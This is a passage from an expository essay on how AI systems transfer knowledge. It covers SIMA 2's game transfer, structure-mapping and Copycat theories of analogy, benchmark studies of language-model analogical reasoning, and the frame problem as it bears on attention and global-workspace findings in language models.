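Google DeepMind's later agent, SIMA 2, does transfer between separate games. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), it is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, so much of its knowledge comes from outside games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, like a human player. The team first trained it on recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments, mixed with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

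The team kept some games out of training, including Minecraft and ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, such as mining coal or fighting zombies. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, which did not include Gemini, completed tasks in two. In ASKA, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

People who had experience with video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team therefore thinks SIMA 2 is approaching human performance on a first encounter with a game, but warns against direct comparison because people and the agent failed in different ways. Only first attempts counted because people learn a game's mechanics within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 also improved in ASKA with practice,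 but this took further rounds of training in which another Gemini model scored its attempts.

ASKA and Minecraft are fairly close to the training games. They look different and have their own menus and rules, but the player mostly does familiar things like exploring, gathering materials, crafting tools, building and fighting. Gemini could also have learned about Minecraft from the vast amount of writing and video about it online. ASKA is a better test in this respect because it only came out in 2024.

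The team also tried SIMA 2 in two settings less like its training games, but did not measure success rates. One was The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device, which none of the training games had. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it step-by-step instructions. It also found its way to landmarks in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, another AI model. These scenes look even less like the training games, but SIMA 2 had practised walking to a visible target in all of those games.

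Gemini's general knowledge was not enough without game training. Gemini Flash-Lite alone succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 1 had plenty of game training but made almost no progress in Minecraft. The broad transfer therefore seems to need both general knowledge and game training. However, SIMA 2 also trained on an additional game and new kinds of data, so comparing it with SIMA 1 does not isolate the effect of Gemini.

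The game training also weakened some of Gemini's earlier abilities. After both stages, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The paper calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the last two losses. Most of the loss in mathematics and science was already there after the training on recorded play, and the mathematics score partly recovered afterwards, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. The losses occurred even though the team had mixed data like Gemini's original training data into the game recordings to prevent them.

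## Analogy between domains

SIMA 2 handled a new game partly because chopping wood and mining ore look much the same across games. An analogy can carry knowledge even between situations that look nothing alike. A plumber who has never studied heating can work out a lot about a radiator by treating heat as something that flows, like water, from high to low.

### Matching relations

Much later work on analogy starts from structure mapping, a theory the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. It represents each situation as a list of statements. Some describe an attribute of one thing ("the water is clear"), some describe a relation between things ("the beaker has a higher pressure than the vial"), and some describe a relation between whole statements ("the difference in pressure causes the flow"). Drawing an analogy means pairing the things in one situation with the things in another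 so that the relations still hold, whether or not the paired things resemble each other. If several pairings would work, people prefer one that preserves a connected system of relations, especially causal ones, to one that preserves a few isolated facts. Gentner called this preference systematicity.

She later worked with Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus on the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that implements the theory. One of its standard examples compares water with heat. In the source, the familiar situation, a pipe connects a large beaker of water to a small vial. In the target, the situation to be explained, a metal bar connects a cup of hot coffee to an ice cube.

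| Water (source) | Heat (target) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| greater(pressure of beaker, pressure of vial) | greater(temperature of coffee, temperature of ice cube) | match |
| flow(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | flow(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) | match |
| cause(pressure statement, flow statement) | missing | becomes an inference |
| greater(diameter of beaker, diameter of vial) | missing | drops out |
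| liquid(water), flat-top(water) | liquid(coffee), flat-top(coffee) | drops out |
| clear(beaker) | missing | drops out |

The program starts by listing every possible match, including bad ones. Water can match coffee because both are liquids with a flat top. Relations must be identical but quantities can differ, so pressure and diameter can each match temperature, since the statements about all three use "greater". The program then combines the matches that are consistent with each other, allowing each thing only one partner. The two flow statements pair the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the water with the heat and the pipe with the bar. Pairing water with coffee would conflict with these pairs, so the program drops their shared attributes. It matches temperature with pressure rather than diameter because the source connects pressure to the flow through "cause", and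 the diameters to nothing. Finally, the program copies the missing "cause" relation to the target, which produces a new statement that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

This is only a guess until someone checks it. The same analogy suggests that heat has weight, because water does, and so a poker should weigh more when hot. Careful weighing in the eighteenth century found no difference.

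Structure mapping explains how two situations correspond once a person has both in mind, but not how the person thinks of the source, such as water. Psychologists therefore treat retrieving a source, mapping it onto the target and checking the inference as separate processes.

### The radiation problem

People are much worse at retrieving a source than at mapping it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in 1980 with a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. Rays strong enough to destroy a patient's tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of college students find it unaided.

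Gick and Holyoak had students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes over them, so he splits his army into small groups, which approach along different roads. About 30% of the students then solved the tumour problem, rising to about 75% with a hint that the story might help. The hint contained nothing about rays or tumours. It seems that nearly half the students could map the story onto the problem but hadn't noticed the connection, although they had read the story only minutes before.

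This may partly explain why experiments find so little far transfer in people. A pupil may be able to apply a principle from one lesson elsewhere but not think of it, and a test without a hint will then record no transfer.

### Hand-built descriptions

The Structure-Mapping Engine does not have to retrieve anything, and David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1992 that programs like it hardly have to find the analogy either. In the table, both situations contain a relation named "flow" with the same four places: where the flow starts, where it ends, what flows and what it flows through. Whoever described a cooling cup of coffee this way had already made the real discovery, that heat behaves like a fluid. They had also left out the colour of the cup, the smell of the coffee and thousands of other facts. On this view, the hard part of analogy is finding a description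 that is useful for the comparison being made, and a program that starts from finished descriptions skips that part.

Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, a program that forms its descriptions of a problem while working on it. It solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to?" Small pieces of code examine parts of the strings, selected partly at random, and detect that b follows a, that c follows b, and that c was replaced by its successor, d. The obvious rule, replacing the last letter with its successor, fails for xyz because z has no successor in Copycat's alphabet.

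The program then has to look for another description. It may identify a as the first letter of the alphabet and z as the last, and pair the two. This activates the concept "opposite" in Copycat's network of related concepts, and other concepts can then slip to their opposites. "Last letter of the string" becomes "first letter", and "successor" becomes "predecessor". The new rule replaces x with w, giving wyz. Many runs don't reach this answer and produce a more literal one, such as xyd.

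Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues replied in 1998 that people had also built Copycat's concepts by hand, for a tiny world of letters, and that nobody had shown its method would work elsewhere. The Structure-Mapping Engine had worked with descriptions that came from other programs, such as simulators of physical processes. They also argued that a system can revise its descriptions without merging everything into one process, because a separate component can redescribe the situations after a poor match and let the mapper try again. Their reply is a good answer to the charge that someone rigs every example, but people still chose the vocabulary the simulators use to describe the world, so part of the objection stands.

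A system with one fixed representation struggles with analogy because it cannot redescribe anything. In chess, a fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once, so the opponent can save only one. Go players make similar double threats against groups of stones. To see the likeness, a player has to describe both as a move that makes two threats when the opponent can answer only one. No part of AlphaZero's chess program can restate a position in terms that would also fit Go. Some numbers inside the network may well respond to forks, but no step compares them with anything outside chess.

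Soemers and colleagues mapped board games to one another by hand to transfer networks between them, but the transferred networks still mostly lost when the games were distinct.

### Language models and altered alphabets

A large language model can take in any situation described in words and write new descriptions itself. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested whether such a model can reason by analogy on problems it was not directly trained on. They compared a late-2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

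One of their tests, the digit matrix, was new. It is a 3×3 grid of numbers that follows rules along its rows or columns, and the solver fills in the last cell. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of matrix problem, though the best student got everything right. It also beat the students' average on letter strings and at least matched people on three of four sets of word analogies. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the matrix results on the same problems with another model, Mixtral-8x7B.

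Stories were harder for GPT-3. Each problem gave a source story and two candidates that described similar events, but only one preserved what caused what. When the candidates had different characters from the source, GPT-3's choices were not clearly better than guessing. The students did well, and 15 of 54 chose correctly every time across the near and far versions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in a preliminary test.

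Puzzles based on the alphabet and on number sequences are common in the text that models train on, so a model might score well because the puzzles resemble that text. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed testing for this by changing an arbitrary convention while keeping the procedure the same. Arithmetic in base 9, for example, follows the same steps as arithmetic in base 10, but people rarely write it down. Models of the time, including GPT-4, scored above chance on most of the altered tasks but lower than on the usual versions.

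For letter strings, the arbitrary convention is the order of the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, scrambled this order, made some of the steps two letters long instead of one, and found that GPT-3's performance fell. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger test on the models and about 260 people. They used fictional alphabets in which 2 to 20 letters had moved, or short sequences of symbols that served as an alphabet. If the alphabet begins a u c d e, for example, the successor rule turns a u c d into a u c e. They also altered the digit matrices by moving the blank to a random cell or replacing the digits with symbols.

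| Percentage correct | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest problems, all alphabets | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| Letter strings, hardest problems, normal and scrambled alphabets | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| Digit matrices, blank in the last cell | 71.5 | not tested | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Digit matrices, blank in a random cell | 77.1 | not tested | 48.0 | 47.7 |
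| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4 | not tested | 79.0 | 79.2 |

People did about as well on the simplest letter problems with unfamiliar alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' scores fell sharply. Both people and models did badly with every alphabet on the hardest problems, where the target might run backwards and have irrelevant letters mixed in.

Webb and colleagues had already responded to the alphabet tests in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argue that finding a letter's place in a scrambled alphabet requires counting, which language models do badly, so a low score may show weak counting rather than weak analogy. They gave problems in a scrambled alphabet to 196 people and to GPT-4. Without tools, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the people. When it could write and run code, which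 it mostly used to look up the positions of letters, it did about as well. Roughly 46% of its remaining errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example, similar to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people's errors. GPT-4 did nearly as well on a second scrambled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had newly made up, so it was probably not remembering the problems.

However, the two versions differed in more than the use of code. The version without code was instructed to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning first, so some of the improvement may have come from working step by step. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether their models could name the letter before or after a given one in each fictional alphabet, and they mostly could. This makes trouble with counting a weaker explanation for errors when the rule moves only one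 letter along, although finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several letters and a rule. Still, GPT-4 could find the right rule in an alphabet it had not seen before, which would be surprising if it could only imitate familiar puzzles.

Counting does not so easily explain the results on matrices with a moved blank. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48% on these, while people did slightly better than before. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it was not confused about where the blank was. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so it was not relying on familiar runs of digits either. One possible reason for the drop is that a blank in the last cell lets the model treat the puzzle as text to continue, which is what it was pretrained to do.

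The story results were also fragile. In Webb and colleagues' own data, GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found no order effect in people. Story length seems to matter too. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) cites a test with a small bank of analogous stories. When each story was one sentence long, people scored 96% and GPT-4 scored 89.1%. With 30-sentence stories, people scored 73.3% and GPT-4 scored 60.7%.

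Nearly all these tests supply the source story, so they measure mapping and not retrieval. Webb and colleagues informally tested GPT-3 on the radiation problem. Given only the problem, GPT-3 proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When it was first given the story of the general, it proposed converging rays and could explain that the general corresponds to the doctor and the army to the rays. When two unrelated stories were included as well, it proposed the injection again until it was prompted to consider the earlier stories.

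That resembles what people do, but GPT-3 only had to search a few paragraphs of text, whereas a person has years of memories to search. GPT-3 kept no record of past episodes, and once the general's story was no longer in its input, it proposed the injection again. Repeating the test on a newer model would be difficult because the problem and its solution are well known, and the model might have memorized them.

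The GPT models in this dispute date from late 2022 to early 2024. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and excluded models trained specifically for reasoning.

### Far analogies in newer models

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on analogies between familiar things and coloured grids. In each of its 200 tasks, the model sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must produce the "after" grid for a new case. The tasks use the format of the ARC-AGI puzzles, with rules drawn from things like shadows, pulleys and cats. In one task, thinking of melting ice gives most of the rule. Teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the resulting cold water fills as many cells as the ice and hot water did together.

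Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, with one attempt at each task. The models had 12 attempts, and the table counts a success if any attempt was right.

| Percentage correct | Exact answer | Allowing small slips |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, average | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2 | 43.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

The gap would be wider with equal numbers of attempts. But the researchers left each model at its default amount of reasoning, which may have held some of them back and could partly explain Claude's very low score. One researcher marked all the answers by hand, so the column for exact answers is more reliable.

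Analogy's share of the gap is less clear. The students also wrote down what each task reminded them of, and those who named something fitting were much more likely to have the right answer. But they could fill in the two parts in either order, so solving the puzzle may have suggested the analogy. One task represents Kepler's second law, by which the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Solvers can get it right without thinking of planets if they notice that the purple area stays the same size, but only one of the six people who tried it succeeded.

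On the pulley tasks, Gemini named the right analogy every time and solved 67% of them, while GPT 5.2 never named it and solved none. This is only one category of task, but the result suggests that GPT 5.2 had trouble finding a source for the analogy.

Chen and colleagues then built a harness, ConceptSIR, modelled partly on Copycat. Gemini 3 Pro generates ideas about what the grids might represent, then related ideas. GPT 5.2 turns each idea into a program, and the system runs the program on the examples and corrects it. ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 tasks, chosen mostly because the models had seldom or never solved them directly. One of the solved tasks was about the refraction of light. None of the four models had solved it in 12 attempts, but once "refraction" was among the generated ideas, GPT 5.2 needed only two rounds of correction.

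Retrieval was therefore part of the difficulty, as it is for people with the radiation problem, but not all of it. In a task about candles burning down on a cake, the system could start from the right idea and still produce programs that fitted every example but failed on the new case. The models working alone also had no chance to run a program and correct it, so the search for ideas does not explain all of the system's advantage over them.

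A model might also represent an analogy internally but fail to use it when it answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) tested for this with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from the numbers inside a network. In one task, two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb, and the score reaches 1 when every analogous story ranks above all the others. Small Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, scored about 0.35 whether they were probed or asked directly, so there was no sign that they represented analogies they failed to use. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82.

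The paper's title matches the results of only its other task, finding phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". The probes scored 0.93, whereas the Llama models scored less than 0.18 when prompted. But parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between them scored 0.98. The prompts listed the candidates in shuffled order to remove such clues. The probes may have relied on position, so this is weak evidence that the models had recognised an analogy and failed to report it.

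Two other studies from 2026 looked at how training produces analogies. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used the planning problem of finding the shortest time needed to finish a job, such as making a salad, when some steps can overlap. They wrote the same problems in plain language, as graphs and as computer code. The three versions have identical structure, so they map onto each other perfectly.

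Training on the graph or code version of the problems produced high scores on that version but did not reliably help with the plain-language one. This was true of both supervised methods and reinforcement learning in three families of small models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2). Reinforcement learning on graphs followed by reinforcement learning on plain language did help. A small Qwen model trained in this order solved 78.2% of the plain-language problems, compared with 69.8% after the same number of steps on plain language alone. In the reverse order it solved only 43.1%, though finishing with graphs may have overwritten some of what it had learned from the plain-language problems. Lin and colleagues did not train larger models, because those already did the task reasonably well.

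Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, also found that order matters, in a mathematical analysis of how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could come to make analogies. They studied a single simplified block that learns facts one at a time. In their example it learns that pikas have feathers, that finches have feathers and that pikas are birds. The test is whether it then answers that finches are birds. (A real pika is a small furry mammal, but Xu and colleagues measure whether the property carries over and not whether it is true.)

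The network turns each animal into a vector, a list of numbers. Training pushes the vectors for pikas and finches into nearly the same direction because both animals require the answer "feathers". When a later layer learns to answer "bird" for pikas, it also answers "bird" for finches because its input is almost the same. Xu and colleagues prove that training on all the facts together makes the block carry over every such property if the vectors are long enough, the starting weights and learning rate are small, and the facts about shared properties come up often enough.

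If the block learns the facts in stages, it has to learn what the animals share before it learns the new property. Suppose it first learns that finches have feathers and that pikas are birds, and only later that pikas have feathers. It can get all three facts right and still fail to conclude that finches are birds. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory.

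Xu and colleagues define an analogy as an inference from shared properties to a further one, and consider this consistent with Gentner's structure-mapping theory. Their definition can cover relations if a pair of things is treated as a single object. But the two animals in their example share feathers, which are an attribute, and structure mapping ignores attributes. A beaker and a cup of coffee can correspond without sharing any property, if they play the same role in a system of causes. The proof shows how a property passes between things the network already represents similarly, but not how a network would find such a correspondence.

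## Judging what is relevant

To solve the tumour problem, a student has to pick one story about a fortress out of everything she knows. Much of everyday thinking requires the same kind of selection, though people seldom notice themselves doing it. AI researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to prove from written axioms that a plan would work, such as looking up someone's number in a phone book and then dialing it. The proof for this plan failed at first because the axioms did not include the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book.

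The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then carries it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can exclude it by adding another rule, called a frame axiom. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

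The obvious remedy is a default rule that everything stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule because in it, new facts never cancel an old conclusion. But a default conclusion must be withdrawn if, for instance, the robot moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers developed logics that allow such exceptions, and by the late 1990s they had more or less solved this version of the problem.

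Philosophers took up a wider version of the problem, asking how a thinker with many beliefs finds the few that matter to what it is doing. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces it with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out. It has the bomb's location in its memory but does not work out that the bomb will come along. A second robot is built to deduce the side effects of a plan before acting. The bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to sort implications into relevant and irrelevant, is still listing the ones to ignore when the bomb goes off.

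Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' versions only superficially related to the original. This seems fair as history, since a default rule lets the robot assume that the walls keep their colour but does nothing to direct its attention to the bomb. The wider problem still needs an answer, whatever it is called. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to context-dependent relevance.

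Suppose a robot knows 10,000 facts, far fewer than any adult. Checking them one at a time is not enough, because facts often matter only in combination. "The bomb is on the wagon" matters because of "the plan is to move the wagon". The number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

At a thousand pairs a second, checking every pair takes almost 14 hours, and checking every group of three takes more than five years. A faster computer would shorten the search, but the robot would still need a test of relevance to apply to each pair, and the right test changes with the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant change is that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, but that the shelf under the cup is clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could list what is relevant in each context, but the robot can only recognise a context from its relevant features,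 so it would first have to judge which features are relevant, a problem the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw as an endless regress.

### Fodor's argument about modules

Jerry Fodor used the problem in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) to argue that a mind cannot consist only of modules. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A module uses only its own inputs and knowledge.
2. Anything a person knows could turn out to bear on whether she should accept a new belief.
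3. How well a new belief is supported depends on her whole body of belief.
4. So modules alone cannot decide what to believe.

The first premise is mostly a definition. Fodor called the property informational encapsulation and thought perception has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* quotes him as saying that the data bearing on a perceptual hypothesis include "considerably less than the organism may know". Visual illusions are the usual example. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

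The second premise rules out any fixed list of relevant topics. Whether to carry an umbrella normally depends on the sky, but it could also depend on whether a film crew down the road is using a rain machine.

The third concerns the whole set of beliefs rather than any one of them. If a neighbour reports seeing a ghost, believing her would mean revising many beliefs about death and physics, whereas supposing she had a bad dream would change almost nothing. Examining her report alone would not reveal this difference.

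If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Carruthers objects in *On Fodor's Problem* (2003) that Fodor makes the problem look harder than it is by treating individual thought as if it were science. Science is public, relies on written records and changes over months or centuries, while a person thinks privately, often without aids, and takes seconds or minutes. The objection weakens the third premise more than the second. A person doesn't weigh all her beliefs before picking up an umbrella, but a single unexpected fact can still change her mind about taking it.

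Fodor also drew the much stronger conclusion that cognitive science could not explain how people form beliefs or see analogies. He argued that a process that can use any belief has to search all of them, and that there are far too many to search. In 2000 he wrote that thinking in general is probably not computation. Most replies to Fodor address these stronger claims.

### Why narrow systems escape the problem

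A chess program never has to work out whether something outside the game matters, because its designers decided that in advance. AlphaZero's input does not include the opponent's temper or smoke in the hall. This choice is safe because nothing off the board affects which moves are legal or which positions are checkmate.

People chose the inputs to AlphaZero's network, so it only had to learn which pieces matter most in a given position. A network can get even this wrong, as KataGo did with large rings of stones.

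Dennett describes making a midnight snack, a task with no such boundary. He needs to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with the hand that is holding the jar. He would also change his plan if he learned that the turkey was poisoned or the plate dirty. A sandwich machine with a dirty-plate sensor would handle the dirty plate because its designer thought of that problem, but it would still serve the poisoned turkey.

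### Cheap rules and parallel search

One reply to Fodor is that a thinker can use rules that take little computation and usually work. The AI researcher Drew McDermott called one such rule the "sleeping dog" strategy. After taking the cup from the cupboard, the robot updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard and leaves the rest of its memory unchanged. If the cup held a spoon, the robot will be wrong about where the spoon is. People make such mistakes too, and most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to use a story they had read minutes earlier. Demanding a rule that never fails would therefore be unreasonable.

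Fodor accepted that people are fallible but thought this left open the main question of how any rule for judging relevance draws a sensible line between what to consider and what to ignore. In *Fodor’s Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) ask a more modest question, which is how a mind that can't know in advance what will be relevant could still have expectations about relevance that are better than arbitrary. This seems a better question because expectations can come from experience and can be wrong.

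Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, dispute the claim that there is too much to search. A program can search a large memory quickly. If it keeps 10,000 items in a balanced, sorted tree, it can find any one of them in about 14 comparisons, and a billion items need about 30. Web search engines find pages among billions in a fraction of a second. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

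Shanahan and Baars therefore want to remove the central searcher. In global workspace theory, which Baars developed in the 1980s, many specialist processes run at once and compete for a shared workspace with limited capacity. The winner's information is broadcast to all the others, they respond to it, and the competition starts again. On this theory, when someone sees an elephant in an inkblot, a process that is always checking for elephant shapes has responded strongly and won the competition. No central process has to check the blot against a list of possibilities such as a face or a butterfly. In Dennett's room, a process that deals with explosives could likewise respond to the bomb without any process having to consider the walls.

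MAC/FAC, a program that retrieves analogies, first makes a quick, crude comparison between the current problem and every case in memory. It then runs the Structure-Mapping Engine on the most promising few. If each comparison has its own processor, the time needed depends on the length of the descriptions, not on the number of cases in memory.

This is a good answer to the claim that the search is impossibly large, but it explains less well how the search finds the right things. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each specialist could rate its own relevance and the highest rating could win, but they don't explain where accurate ratings would come from. A process that looks for elephant shapes can base its rating on the shape, and they acknowledge that the inkblot is a case of literal similarity, not true analogy. The fortress and the tumour look nothing alike, so a crude first comparison could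 easily miss the fortress story.

### Learned attention

Language models get their relevance ratings from training. In a transformer, the calculation that does this is called attention. For the word it is currently processing, the network computes a list of d numbers called a query, q. For that word and each earlier one, it computes a key k and a value v, which are also lists of numbers. The weight that word j receives is

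a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_i / √d)

where the sum runs over all the words so far. The network then adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the result on. If three words have scores (q · k / √d) of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Nobody programs the scores. Training adjusts the network so that words which help it predict the text tend to get high ones.

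Comparing each word in a 10,000-word text with every earlier word takes 49,995,000 comparisons, the same as the number of pairs among the robot's 10,000 facts. A standard transformer makes all of these comparisons several times in every layer, and modern hardware does this quickly because each one only requires multiplying two lists of numbers. The number of pairs was therefore never a decisive obstacle, since a system can check them all if it has a measure of relevance that is quick to compute, and training can produce one.

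Transformers are also compatible with the numbered part of Fodor's argument. A layer that can use any word in the input is hardly a module in his sense, at least with respect to that input. But transformers do count against his further claim that no computation could work this way.

Attention has its own weaknesses. It selects among the words in the input, but most of what a model knows is in its weights, and something in the input has to trigger that knowledge. Irrelevant words also never get an attention weight of exactly zero. If one useful word scores 3 and a thousand useless ones score 0, the useful word gets only 2% of the total. With a score of 10 it would get 96%, so the network has to learn to separate useful words from useless ones by a wider margin as texts get longer. A learned measure of relevance can also be wrong outside training, as it was for the CoinRun agent, which learned,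 in effect, that the coin didn't matter.

### A workspace in language models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something like a global workspace inside the models of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They began with concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. To find them, they measured how a small change in the network's internal numbers h at layer ℓ and word t affects the final layer at the same word or a later one, t′, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

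J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying the model's internal numbers by J_ℓ and applying its usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. A high score means that the model's current state would make it more likely to say that word, on average across many contexts. Averaging separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's use in a particular sentence.

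Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Words such as "halfway" and "done" scored highly although they appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers call the set of internal states made up of a few such concepts the J-space. The model can report these concepts, maintain them when told to and use them in many kinds of task. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The J-space holds only a small part of what the network represents at any moment, and it works this way only in a middle band of layers. Its contents also connect with more of the network's weights than other representations do, as expected of information that many processes share.

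This resembles the workspace of the theory in function more than in structure. A transformer has no obvious counterpart to the brain's separate specialists, and it shares information in a single pass through the layers rather than through loops of activity. Gurnee and colleagues found some competition for entry to the J-space, but don't know whether it resembles the sharp competition that the theory describes in the brain. Their method is approximate, and its basic form detects only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, questioned the team while it was still revising the work, so the work had some outside scrutiny, though from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind it.

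A network can develop a small shared store of concepts through training, without anyone designing one. This is the important finding for Fodor's problem, but a model with such a store could still fill it with the wrong concepts when a problem is unfamiliar.

### Can relevance be computed?

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can fully capture how living things pick out what matters. An algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the possible inputs and operations. Animals live in a "large world", with no complete list of things that might matter and no property that all relevant things share.

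On this view, quick rules of thumb do not help, because an animal must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a rule, and that already requires judging what is relevant. Treating that judgement as another search leads to an endless regress, since each new search needs limits of its own.

One view is that organisms escape the regress because they have goals of their own, starting with staying alive. What is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Water is like thick syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled creature that has to drill through it, but the thickness hardly affects a porpoise, which needs a streamlined body instead. An algorithm's goals come from outside, so nothing is good or bad for the algorithm itself.

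The regress is a serious problem for a program that must define a search before it can act. It is less clearly one for a trained network, which responds to a new situation using what it learned in training, much as an animal starts from what evolution and experience have given it. Jaeger and colleagues reply that programmers still supply the frame, even in machine learning. That is true of AlphaZero. A language model also has a frame, but it includes anything that someone can put into words. A system can also make good judgements about things that have no property in common. For example, classifiers recognise cats in photographs that share no pattern of pixels.

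They also concede that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, their name for this ability, though never completely. They don't say how good the imitation could become, so we can't use their argument to predict which tasks a model will fail. The argument is more relevant to whether anything matters to the model itself. A model that finds the three receipts that affect a user's tax bill relies on the user's goal, which may be enough for that task.

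### Tests with irrelevant information

Researchers can measure part of this ability by adding irrelevant material to a problem and checking whether a model's accuracy falls. Such tests are easier than Dennett's problem in one respect, because the model only has to ignore some of what it is given and doesn't have to think of a fact nobody has mentioned.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) reports that longer reasoning made some models more easily distracted by irrelevant material. Its five main tasks were designed to provoke failures in which accuracy falls as the written reasoning gets longer, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

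*Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared the same questions with and without distractors. The researchers used "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help, because these had the strongest effect of the distractors they tried. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers sorted the answers by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones.

| Benchmark | Longer reasoning, no distractors | Longer reasoning, with distractors |
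|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias in answers) | less accurate | less accurate |
| BBEH-Mini (difficult reasoning) | less accurate | less accurate |
| MuSiQue (questions needing several facts) | more accurate | less accurate |
| TauBench-Retail (customer service) | more accurate | less accurate |

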